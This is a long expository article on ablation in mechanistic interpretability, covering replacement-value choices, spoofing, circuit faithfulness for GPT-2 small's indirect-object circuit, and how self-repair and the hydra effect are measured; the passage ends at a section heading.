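# What ablation can show about the capabilities of neural networks that compensate for damage

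## Ablation and the argument built on it

Ablation is a way of studying a trained neural network by damaging it. A researcher removes or overwrites one part, runs the damaged network on a test, and compares its score with the intact network's. People usually conclude that the part was necessary for whatever the test measures if the score falls, and irrelevant if it holds. The method belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody chose one by one, so researchers have to find out afterwards which parts do what, and switching parts off is an obvious first step. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that other researchers have proposed ablation as a gold standard of evidence in the field.

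The idea comes from the study of brains. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do, and neuropsychologists later applied the same reasoning to patients with brain injuries. Farah (2010), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, an article first printed in 1994, criticised the assumption, generally made in this reasoning, that the effects of damage are local, so that the undamaged parts go on working as before. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, adds that lesion studies almost always rely on this assumption, and that it more or less equates a structure's function with the defects that appear once the structure is gone.

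Networks are in some respects easier to study than brains, which can reorganise themselves in the weeks after an injury. A network's weights are frozen during ablation, so it cannot relearn anything, and the researcher can undo the damage and run the intact network on the same input. But the surviving parts can still respond differently, within a single run, to the altered signals that reach them.

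### How a transformer arrives at its next word

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, and a token whose logit is higher by one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

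Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. At each position in the text the network carries a vector, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position (the embedding), and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole computation as one sum, here in words:

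stream after the last layer = embedding + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + (attention output + MLP output of layer 2) + … and so on through every layer

A layer's attention output is itself the sum of its heads' separate outputs. Attention is usually described differently, with the layer joining the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks add their outputs to the same stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits.

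This additive structure lets a researcher delete one term of the sum without deleting the others, which makes ablation look cleaner than it is, because the later terms depend on the earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a component adds to the stream stays there until a later layer actively removes it, and any later component can read it in the meantime. Deleting the output of one head therefore changes the input of every later component.

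Researchers partly choose what counts as a component. Here, a component is any part of a network that one can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the values that the network computes as it runs). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend over more than one layer. Ablating a head therefore targets a unit defined by the architecture, which need not match any division in the computation the network has learned.

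### What an ablation changes

An ablation is an intervention in the sense used in causal inference. McGrath and colleagues treat the network's computation as a causal graph and write the intervention as do(A = ã), where A is the component's output. A normally depends on the component's input, but the intervention fixes it at ã, and everything downstream is recomputed with its weights unchanged. ã can be a vector of zeros, the component's average output, or its output on some other input, and the choice affects the result.

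A researcher can also intervene on the weights. Setting a head's output matrix to zero silences the head on every input, whereas overwriting activations can target one head at one position in one sentence. Neither method involves further training, unlike many of the "ablation studies" in machine-learning engineering, where developers leave a part out of the design and train the reduced system from scratch to see whether the part was worth having. Because the reduced system can learn to compensate for the missing part during training, its score is informative about the design but much less so about how the original network worked.

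To put a number on the damage, Barez and colleagues take a performance measure M and define the effect of a set of components S on a single input as

effect of S = M(intact network) − M(network with S overwritten)

and then average over the inputs that stand for the behaviour. Dividing the average effect by the intact network's average performance gives what they call the necessity score. It is 0 when the ablation costs nothing and 1 when it takes the whole of the performance. Their definition of necessity matches: a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component does, and ablation is the test.

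### Indirect object identification

The running example from here on is a small task that has become a standard test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and measured success mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A positive difference means that the network gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

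Over 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the network gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. In a sentence with exactly the average logit difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had an average probability of 49%, with the rest going to the other name and every other possible next word. The logit difference ignores those other words, which suits a study of how the network chooses between two names, but it cannot detect damage that lowers the probability of both names by the same factor.

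Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour by a circuit of 26 attention heads. *Circuit* is the field's word for the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour, as the glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) puts it. In outline the IOI circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that this name has already occurred.
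2. A second group carries that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, the name movers, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The name-mover heads matter most for what follows. There are three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues found that they place 0.59 of their attention, on average, on the correct name. To check that the heads really copy, they took the stream at the position of a name, passed it through the head's own matrices as if the head attended to that name alone, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. So there is good evidence, independent of any ablation, about what these heads do in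 the intact network. (The circuit also contains backup heads, which take up the copying mainly when the name movers are out of action.)

### Contribution, performance and capability

People who discuss ablation results often fail to distinguish between a component's contribution, the network's performance on a test, and the capability the test is supposed to measure.

A component's contribution is what it does towards the output in the intact network, on given inputs. For a name mover, calculating this takes little more than arithmetic. McGrath and colleagues hold the network's final normalisation step at its value from the original run, which makes the logits a linear function of the stream. The margin between "Mary" and "John" then splits into one term per component, which measures how far that component's output points towards "Mary" and away from "John". Terms can be negative. Wang and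 colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, whose outputs point away from the correct name. Terms can also be close to zero for components that matter a great deal. A head that detects the repeated "John", for example, need not write anything in favour of "Mary" itself, because it contributes through the name movers.

Performance is a test score that depends on the whole network, the prompts and the scoring rule. The scoring rule alone can determine whether an ablation appears to have any effect. Suppose damage cuts the logit difference on a sentence from 3.56 to 1, a drop of more than two thirds. The network still gets the answer right, so its accuracy would not change. Published scores for the intact model also vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI, nearly twenty points below the 2022 figure. The network is the same,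 so the gap must come from how the two studies tested it.

Capability is harder to define. It is roughly what the network can do over the whole range of cases that the name of the ability suggests, including cases outside the test. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how it can differ from performance. Since the circuit works by detecting repetition, they inserted a sentence that repeats the *correct* name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. This doesn't change who gives what to whom, and a human reader would not hesitate. But the average margin dropped to 1.23, and the network gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The 99.3% score on the original templates is therefore better evidence that GPT-2 small can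 find the name that occurs only once than that it can identify indirect objects.

Much work on circuits defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, as Barez and colleagues describe. This definition is convenient and harmless for many purposes, but it makes a claim about the capability a claim about the dataset. Anyone who wants to claim more has to argue for it separately.

In an ablation experiment, researchers measure a network's performance with and without a component. They use those two numbers to infer both what the component contributed and what the network is capable of.

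### The five premises

Suppose a researcher ablates a name-mover head, sees the margin fall, and concludes that the head is part of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. This conclusion relies on the expectation that losing an important component will degrade performance. McGrath and colleagues call that expectation natural and remark that it even looks like a reasonable definition of importance. The inference feels immediate, but the full argument from ablation has five premises.

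1. *The intervention removes the component's information and does nothing else.* This fails if the replacement value is so unlike anything the network met in training that later components malfunction because of the value itself.
2. *The rest of the network works as before.* Frozen weights guarantee only that each later component applies the same function, and its output can still change when its input does, as in self-repair, where the change makes up for part of the loss.
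3. *No other component could do the same job, so that no fall in the score means no role.* If either of two components is enough by itself, removing one at a time leaves the score intact both times, and each looks useless.
4. *The fall is particular to this ability.* A network too damaged to continue any sentence will also fail to continue sentences about Mary and John.
5. *A lower score means less of the ability.* The ablation may instead have disturbed something that only the test requires, such as a format for answers or a shortcut that happens to work on its prompts.

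The conclusion is that the component belongs to the ability's causal basis, meaning the parts and interactions inside the network that produce its performance on that ability.

Premise 2 is the locality assumption that Farah criticised in neuropsychology, applied to a system where researchers can check it. The two common interpretations of an ablation rely on different premises. Someone who concludes from an unchanged score that a head is irrelevant relies above all on the premise that nothing substitutes for the head. Someone who concludes from a lower score that the head is necessary doesn't need that premise, because any substitutes were evidently not enough. They do have to show that the replacement value did not cause the fall, that the damage was not general, and that the test measures the ability.

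The failures also affect the measurement in different ways. A replacement value that breaks later components makes the effect too large, and compensation makes it too small. General damage or a badly chosen test leaves the number unchanged, but the number then measures something other than the intended capability. If ablating a head reduces the margin by a tenth, its necessity score is 0.1 whether the head is a minor part of the mechanism or a major part whose loss the rest of the network has mostly compensated for.

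## What replaces the removed activation

The argument's first premise is that an ablation removes a component's information and does nothing else. Strictly speaking, no ablation satisfies this premise, because a researcher who removes an output has to put another value in its place, and later components will respond to that value too. Even with a vector of zeros, whether the replacement acts as the absence of a signal depends on what the later components learned to do with it.

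### The main kinds of ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the options in a common notation. M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, and M_A(x, a) is its output when component A has the value a instead of its usual A(x). The reference distribution D is the collection of inputs that supplies the replacement values. The four main methods are:

- **Zero ablation:** M_A(x, 0).
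- **Mean ablation:** M_A(x, E[A(X′)]), where E[A(X′)] is A's average output over inputs X′ from D.
- **Resample ablation:** M_A(x, A(X′)), where X′ is a single input drawn at random from D, independently of x.
- **Optimal ablation:** M_A(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))], the average loss over inputs X from D.

The loss L is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated network's next-token probabilities are from the intact network's. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and positive when they differ, even if the ablation improves the answers.

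Zero ablation is the only one of the four that needs no reference distribution. It shows how the network performs when the component adds nothing to the stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that this is equivalent to deleting the component. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a bias term, a fixed vector added on every input, so it removes only what varies across D. Resampling shows what happens when the component processes the wrong input. Optimal ablation shows how well the rest of the network could do if the component had no access to the input and its output were fixed at the most favourable value.

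The choice of reference distribution affects what mean ablation removes. In every IOI prompt the next word is a name, so a component's mean over IOI prompts can still carry the information that a name comes next, whereas its mean over ordinary text would mostly lose it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that mechanism as given.

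Miller and colleagues demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr compiled from a short program, so its algorithm is known in advance. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One attention head uses the token positions, which it gets directly from the input. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling doesn't change them and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on resampling, against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three to work on single connections and graded them all against the circuit defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

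Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is independent of the current input, as it is in all four methods above. A *partial* ablation keeps some information about the input. Adding random noise to an activation is partial, and so is counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from an edited version of the same input. For IOI, the edited version is the same sentence with other names, so the component loses the names but keeps the sentence structure. Counterfactual ablation is precise where it works, but the edited input must match the original at almost every word position. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't match because "not" shifts every later word by one position.

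### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 10 on half of a task's inputs and 12 on the other half, and a later component receives that output minus 11. In the intact network, the later component receives −1 or +1. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, so the later component receives −11, which is eleven times as strong as any signal it normally receives. Mean ablation replaces the output with 11, so the later component receives 0, halfway between the two normal signals. Resampling replaces the output with 10 or 12 at random, so the later component always receives a normal signal, but half the time it is the wrong one for the input.

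To see what this does to a score, let the later component multiply its signal by 4 and use the result as the logit difference between two labels. The intact network then gives the label it favours a probability of 98.2%. All three ablations remove the same information, namely which half the input belongs to, but the losses are very different:

| Ablation | What the network does | Average loss (KL) |
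|---|---|---|
| Mean | gives each label 50% | 0.60 |
| Resample | is unchanged on half the runs, gives the other label 98.2% on the rest | 1.93 |
| Zero | is all but certain of the same label on every input | 21.9 |

A loss of 0.60 results from lacking the information needed to choose a label. Any loss above that comes from the replacement value pushing the network towards a particular answer. Accuracy would not show this difference, because all three networks would get half the inputs right, counting a tie as half.

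The mean does well here only because of how the later component uses the signal. Suppose the later component used only the distance from 11. That distance is 1 on every input, so replacing 10 with 12 through resampling does not affect performance. Mean ablation, however, makes the distance 0, which the later component has never received. A researcher might see performance fall and wrongly conclude that the variation in the first component's output matters. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the network is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error. In most settings the rest of the network is highly nonlinear, and the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

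### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson separate two effects that an ordinary ablation score combines. In *deletion*, the network loses the information about the input that the component's output carried. In *spoofing*, the replacement value inserts other information, which may lead the network to treat the input as a different one. For example, suppose a component signals which name has occurred twice. If its output is replaced with one from a sentence where that name was "Mary", the name movers may attend less to "Mary" and copy "John". Alternatively, the inserted value may conflict with information from the remaining components, producing a combination that never occurred in training and to which later components respond erratically.

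Only the effect of deletion reflects what the component contributed. Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the input, so if two of them give different losses, the difference must come from spoofing. This is why it makes sense to look for the constant that gives the smallest loss.

The proof that no total ablation does better than this constant is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant a. A method that draws its replacement at random, as resampling does, has an average loss of

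E[g(a)], averaged over the values a that it might draw.

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, and a\* is defined as the constant with the smallest g(a). Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they cannot do better than a\* either. The proof assumes that the replacement does not depend on the input. A replacement that did could do better than any constant, so the result does not cover counterfactual ablation.

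Li and Janson then measured all of these losses on the IOI task, ablating every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small one at a time. There is no formula for a\*, so they started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. The third column below gives the part of each method's loss that exceeds the optimal loss, for the median component. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as perhaps the best of the earlier measures.

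| Ablation | Average loss | Share due to spoofing | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | at least 88.9% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | at least 67.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | at least 82.3% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | not separable | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under mean ablation is about three times the loss under the best constant, and the loss under zero ablation is about nine times as large. The gap is even larger on average, with mean ablation giving more than ten times the optimal loss, presumably because the excess is greatest for the components with the largest measured effects. Zero ablation is also the worst at reproducing the counterfactual ranking, so the choice of method affects which components look important as well as how important they look.

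The shares are lower limits because optimal ablation can also give the network misleading information. If a component's output always carries specific information about the input, there may be no constant that represents uncertainty, and even the best constant will bias the network towards some inputs and away from others.

A more serious problem for networks that compensate is that the search for a\* may find a value that elicits mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely to matter much for complex tasks, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting its capacity. That argument is less reassuring for IOI, whose circuit includes backup heads. The best constant for a name mover could be the one that lets its backups take over most smoothly. The low loss would then correctly measure how well GPT-2 small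 can manage without the head, but understate how much the head does when it is there.

### How published results change with the method

Researchers noticed early that the replacement value matters, but they disagreed on which value does less harm. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated growing numbers of units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Setting units to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their mean, so they used zero throughout. García-Carrasco and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2 small. To find how small a network could still complete acronyms such as "CEO", they removed every attention head and MLP block whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a chosen threshold. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20%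 of the non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33%, keeping only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and the remaining network got every validation example right.

García-Carrasco and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that replacing an activation with zero is more likely to give later components unfamiliar inputs than replacing it with its mean. The same reasoning may also explain the opposite result in image networks. The units that Morcos and colleagues studied pass through a function that replaces every negative value with zero, so they often output zero, while a unit that is either off or strongly active may rarely be near its mean. Neither group tested this. If it is right, zero disrupts a network less than the mean does only in networks where zero is an ordinary value, so a preference established in one architecture does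 not carry over to another.

Miller and colleagues examined how much these choices affect the standing of a published circuit. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit by ablating the heads outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference survived, a score known as faithfulness:

faithfulness = (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (logit difference of the intact network) × 100%

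"Interpretability in the Wild" reported that its circuit for identifying indirect objects recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two names. It replaced each removed activation with the mean over sentences that had the same templates but three different names, computed separately at each token position from about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues then varied the details of this procedure.

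Ablating the individual connections outside the circuit, instead of the whole outputs of heads, raised the score substantially. When the ablations also followed the token positions that Wang and colleagues specify for each part of the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name by more than the whole network does. This version corresponds most closely to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, so its poor match with the whole network is awkward. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs. Ablating every token position also lowered the score. Faithfulness rose steadily as the mean was calculated from more sentences.

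Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher number. The percentages also varied widely between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands, probably because the intact network's own logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. The average therefore hides many prompts on which the circuit does not reproduce the network's behaviour.

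The choice of ablation also affects how good the circuit looks for its size. Li and Janson compared it with circuits that a search algorithm found. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower, which makes the hand-built circuit look badly wrong. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since a circuit that researchers built from a detailed understanding of the network ought to be nearly right. The argument is reasonable, but optimal ablation also fits a constant for each component it ablates, which gives an incomplete circuit some help that the other methods do not.

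Miller and colleagues undermine the use of a single percentage to measure how complete the circuit is. None of these results implies that Wang and colleagues identified the wrong heads, and part of the evidence for what the name movers do comes from methods other than ablation.

### The off-distribution objection

The usual objection to ablation is that it puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so its behaviour there may not show how it normally works. Morcos and colleagues warned that performance would probably suffer drastically if they fixed a unit at a value it almost never takes. The objection applies most clearly to zero ablation in language models, but also to mean ablation, as the example with the distance from 11 shows.

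Rejecting every replacement that creates an unnatural combination of activations would rule out nearly every intervention inside a network. Li and Janson observe that the value of one neuron can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Changing that neuron alone therefore produces a combination that would practically never occur naturally, even if the new value is ordinary. This undermines the inference only if later components respond to the replacement in a way that distorts the result. They may respond to an unusual combination as they would to the original, and resampling can distort the result even when every individual value is normal.

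Researchers could avoid the problem by training the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training so that later components learn to treat zero as "no information". But this changes the network under study. Because any component may be missing, dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many of them. Ablation would then give a more accurate measurement, but of a network in which single components matter less.

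Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where their results depend heavily on it. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and channels) that could still do the task when all other nodes were frozen at their mean over the whole training distribution. This is a harder test than freezing them at their mean over the task's prompts, because it also removes information that all those prompts share. For one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, 12 nodes and 9 connections were enough.

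Chan and colleagues, who proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing in 2022, object that mean ablation can take a network off-distribution in an unprincipled way, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that it depends on. Gao and colleagues reply that unfamiliar activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then they should hurt performance much more often than help it. If the circuit still does the task, it probably does so in spite of the ablation. To guard against the loss of variation that matters, Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, and performance collapsed when they ablated only the few nodes in the circuit.

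The argument seems right for the claim that the circuit is sufficient, because there the likely error counts against the hypothesis. In the reverse experiment the error counts in its favour, since we would expect performance to collapse if the nodes are necessary, but also if their mean values disrupt the rest of the network. So the collapse is persuasive only to the extent that mean values at comparable nodes elsewhere do little damage. The search for circuits provides some evidence that they do little, since freezing nearly all the other nodes at their means left performance on the task largely intact. A more direct control would be to ablate equally large sets of similar nodes outside the circuit while leaving the circuit in place.

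Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Replacing the irrelevant nodes with random values from the training distribution was a much harder test for the circuits than replacing them with the mean. But they found that patching activations between pairs of similar prompts was too easy a test. In one task, the model has to recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name in place, and a circuit can score well without the part that copies it. In early experiments, patching between pairs produced better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

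Agreement between methods also helps, because different replacement values are unlikely to distort the network's computation in the same way. Mean and resample ablation each correlate with counterfactual ablation at about 0.83, which suggests that these methods broadly agree on which IOI components matter most. The correlations do not show that any of the methods measures the size of the effect correctly, because spoofing accounts for at least two thirds of the loss for the median component under both mean and resample ablation.

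Li and Janson's proof allows a more precise interpretation of disagreement between ablation methods. If zero ablation causes almost no loss, optimal ablation cannot cause more, so spoofing cannot have made the component falsely appear dispensable. A small loss under zero ablation is therefore good evidence that the network can perform well without the component. A large loss under optimal ablation is good evidence that it cannot, because a loss that persists at the best constant is hard to attribute to the choice of replacement value. A large loss under zero ablation alone, or a small one under optimal ablation alone, is much weaker evidence. This reasoning applies to the average KL loss but not to the logit difference, which a misleading replacement can raise as easily as lower. With either metric, a network that performs well without a component may be compensating for its removal.

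### What to state when reporting an ablation

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that each differed from every other in at least one aspect of its ablation method. A statement such as "ablating the head reduced performance by 40%" is therefore not something another researcher could check, or compare with a second result. For that, a report needs to state:

- what the researchers ablated: whole outputs or single connections, one component or everything outside a circuit, and at which token positions;
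- the replacement value and, unless it is zero, the reference distribution, the number of samples from it, and whether they averaged over each token position separately;
- whether they started from a normal input and destroyed information, or from an altered input and restored it;
- the score, the order in which they averaged and took percentages, and how much the result varied between prompts.

The way activations are averaged can affect the results of mean ablation. IOI prompts differ in length, so only the longest prompt has an activation at its last position, and the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions, which a reader could not guess from the term "mean ablation".

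Conclusions from an ablation should be limited to the information that the replacement removes. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of head 9.9 with its mean over sentences that have the same templates and three unrelated names, and the logit difference falls. This is evidence that the network was using something in the head's output that varies between those sentences, such as which name to copy. It leaves open whether the head also helps the network recognise that a name should come next, because the replacement may still supply that information.

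## How self-repair is measured

The argument's second premise is that the rest of the network works as before when a component is removed. Researchers can test this directly by recording what each later component adds to the output in the intact network and in the ablated one. In language models, they found that later components often respond in ways that offset part of the loss. To quantify this self-repair, researchers need two measures of a component's importance, one that lets the later components respond and one that does not.

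### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from causal inference. Let Y be the output under study, such as the logit of the answer. Let Z be the component, with value z in the intact run and z′ after the ablation, and let M be all the other components, with values m in the intact run and m′ when they respond freely to the ablation. On a single input,

total effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m′) − Y(Z = z, M = m)

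direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z, M = m)

indirect effect = Y(Z = z, M = m′) − Y(Z = z, M = m)

A loss is negative here but positive in the necessity score of Barez and colleagues. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", a later head adds 0.5, and everything else adds 1. When a researcher ablates the first head, the later head adds 1.5 instead of 0.5.

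| Run | First head | Later head | Everything else | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | |
| First head ablated, the rest free to respond | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 (total) |
| First head ablated, the rest held at intact values | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 (direct) |
| First head intact, the rest as in the ablated run | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | +1 (indirect) |

In a transformer, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect if the final normalisation step keeps its original scale. The direct effect of a zero ablation is then the negative of the component's contribution to the answer in the intact run. With resampling, the direct effect also includes the replacement's own contribution to the answer, which is usually negligible if the replacement comes from a suitable prompt.

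A component can have a direct effect on the next word only if it writes to the stream at the last position in the text. Information from any other position has to pass through a later attention head first. In the indirect-object task, the heads that detect the repeated "John" write at an earlier position, so their direct effect is exactly zero and all their influence is indirect.

We would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution to the answer and also deprives later components of an input they may have learned to use. If those components then do worse, the indirect effect adds to the loss. If they never used the input, the indirect effect is zero and the two effects are equal. The total effect can be smaller only if later components add more to the answer, or subtract less from it, after losing this input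 than before.

Direct and total effects sometimes roughly agree. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines attention heads that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Under resampling, the share of such a head's benefit that came from this behaviour was 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect. The shares for copying agreed less well, at 11% and 6.2%. Because these are shares, they would also agree if self-repair reduced the total effect of every behaviour by the same factor, so their agreement is only weak evidence that no repair took place.

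### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested the expectation on a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They made 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements created for evaluating methods of editing what models know, by cutting off the last part of each statement, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Without that subtraction, an equal shift in every logit could be mistaken for damage or repair.

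One study measured the importance of whole attention layers and whole MLP layers in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit in the intact run. The second was the change in the logit under resample ablation, averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts because the effects of single replacements varied substantially.

The two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the loss from ablation, the opposite of what one would expect.

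McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. Layers before the ablated one cannot change, and the ablated layer's contribution drops to about zero, so any other difference is a downstream response. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, but they concede that the name exaggerates, because the ablations still did some damage on average. The later MLP layers also responded. Many of them had been lowering the logit of the top-ranked token, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

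For the full dataset they added up these responses:

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

They calculated this for every layer and every prompt, then fitted a straight line for each attention layer, relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect that the ablation removed. The variance explained by the fit measures how predictable the compensation is. It peaked at layer 23, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect. The slope measures how much of the removed effect the later layers restore. It was below one for every layer after the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

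Compensation can be almost perfectly regular and still be incomplete. If a layer directly adds 1 to the answer's logit and later layers restore 70% of that when it is ablated, the logit falls by only about 0.3. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would put the layer's contribution at less than a third of its real size.

The results differed at the two ends of the network. Ablating early layers had large total effects even though these layers have almost no direct effect, as one would expect of components that mainly provide input to others. The two measures agree for very late layers because few layers come after them that could respond.

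The type of response also depended on depth. When early layers were ablated, changes in later attention layers accounted for the larger share of the response. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that reduced their opposition. The 92% figure therefore comes from a layer where little of the compensation is due to the hydra effect in the strict sense, which is an increase in the contribution of later attention layers.

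The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without any dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues say that their result disproves this. The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still increase it in networks trained with dropout.

### Erasure and backup in two toy functions

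McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of response with a very small model. It has one input u, a component x that copies the input (x = u), and an output

y = x + f(x, u),

where f stands for everything downstream of x. They look for functions f that leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to zero. One solution is erasure, where f = −x. The other, which they call self-repair, is f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. With u = 3 the two work out as follows:

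| Function | Intact network | After setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x = 3, f = −3, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 |
| Self-repair | x = 3, f = 0, y = 3 | x = 0, f = 3, y = 3 |

For both functions, the total effect is zero, the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +3. The direct effect is −3 because removing x while holding f at its intact value lowers the output from 0 to −3 in one case and from 3 to 0 in the other. The functions are therefore indistinguishable by these three measures, and both meet the usual definition of self-repair, which is a downstream change that offsets a lost direct effect.

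But x contributes differently to the output in the two cases. With erasure, x has no net influence even in the intact network, because f always cancels it. With self-repair, x supplies the entire output while it is present, and f replaces it only in its absence. Concluding from the unchanged output that x plays no part would therefore be more or less right for erasure but wrong for self-repair. The downstream component's contribution before the ablation distinguishes the two cases, since it is −3 for erasure and 0 for self-repair. This is why it was worth recording every layer's direct effect in the intact run as well as the size of the change.

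The second function also needs its own access to u, because a backup can restore the right answer only if the information the ablated component used reaches the backup by another route.

### Individual heads on ordinary text

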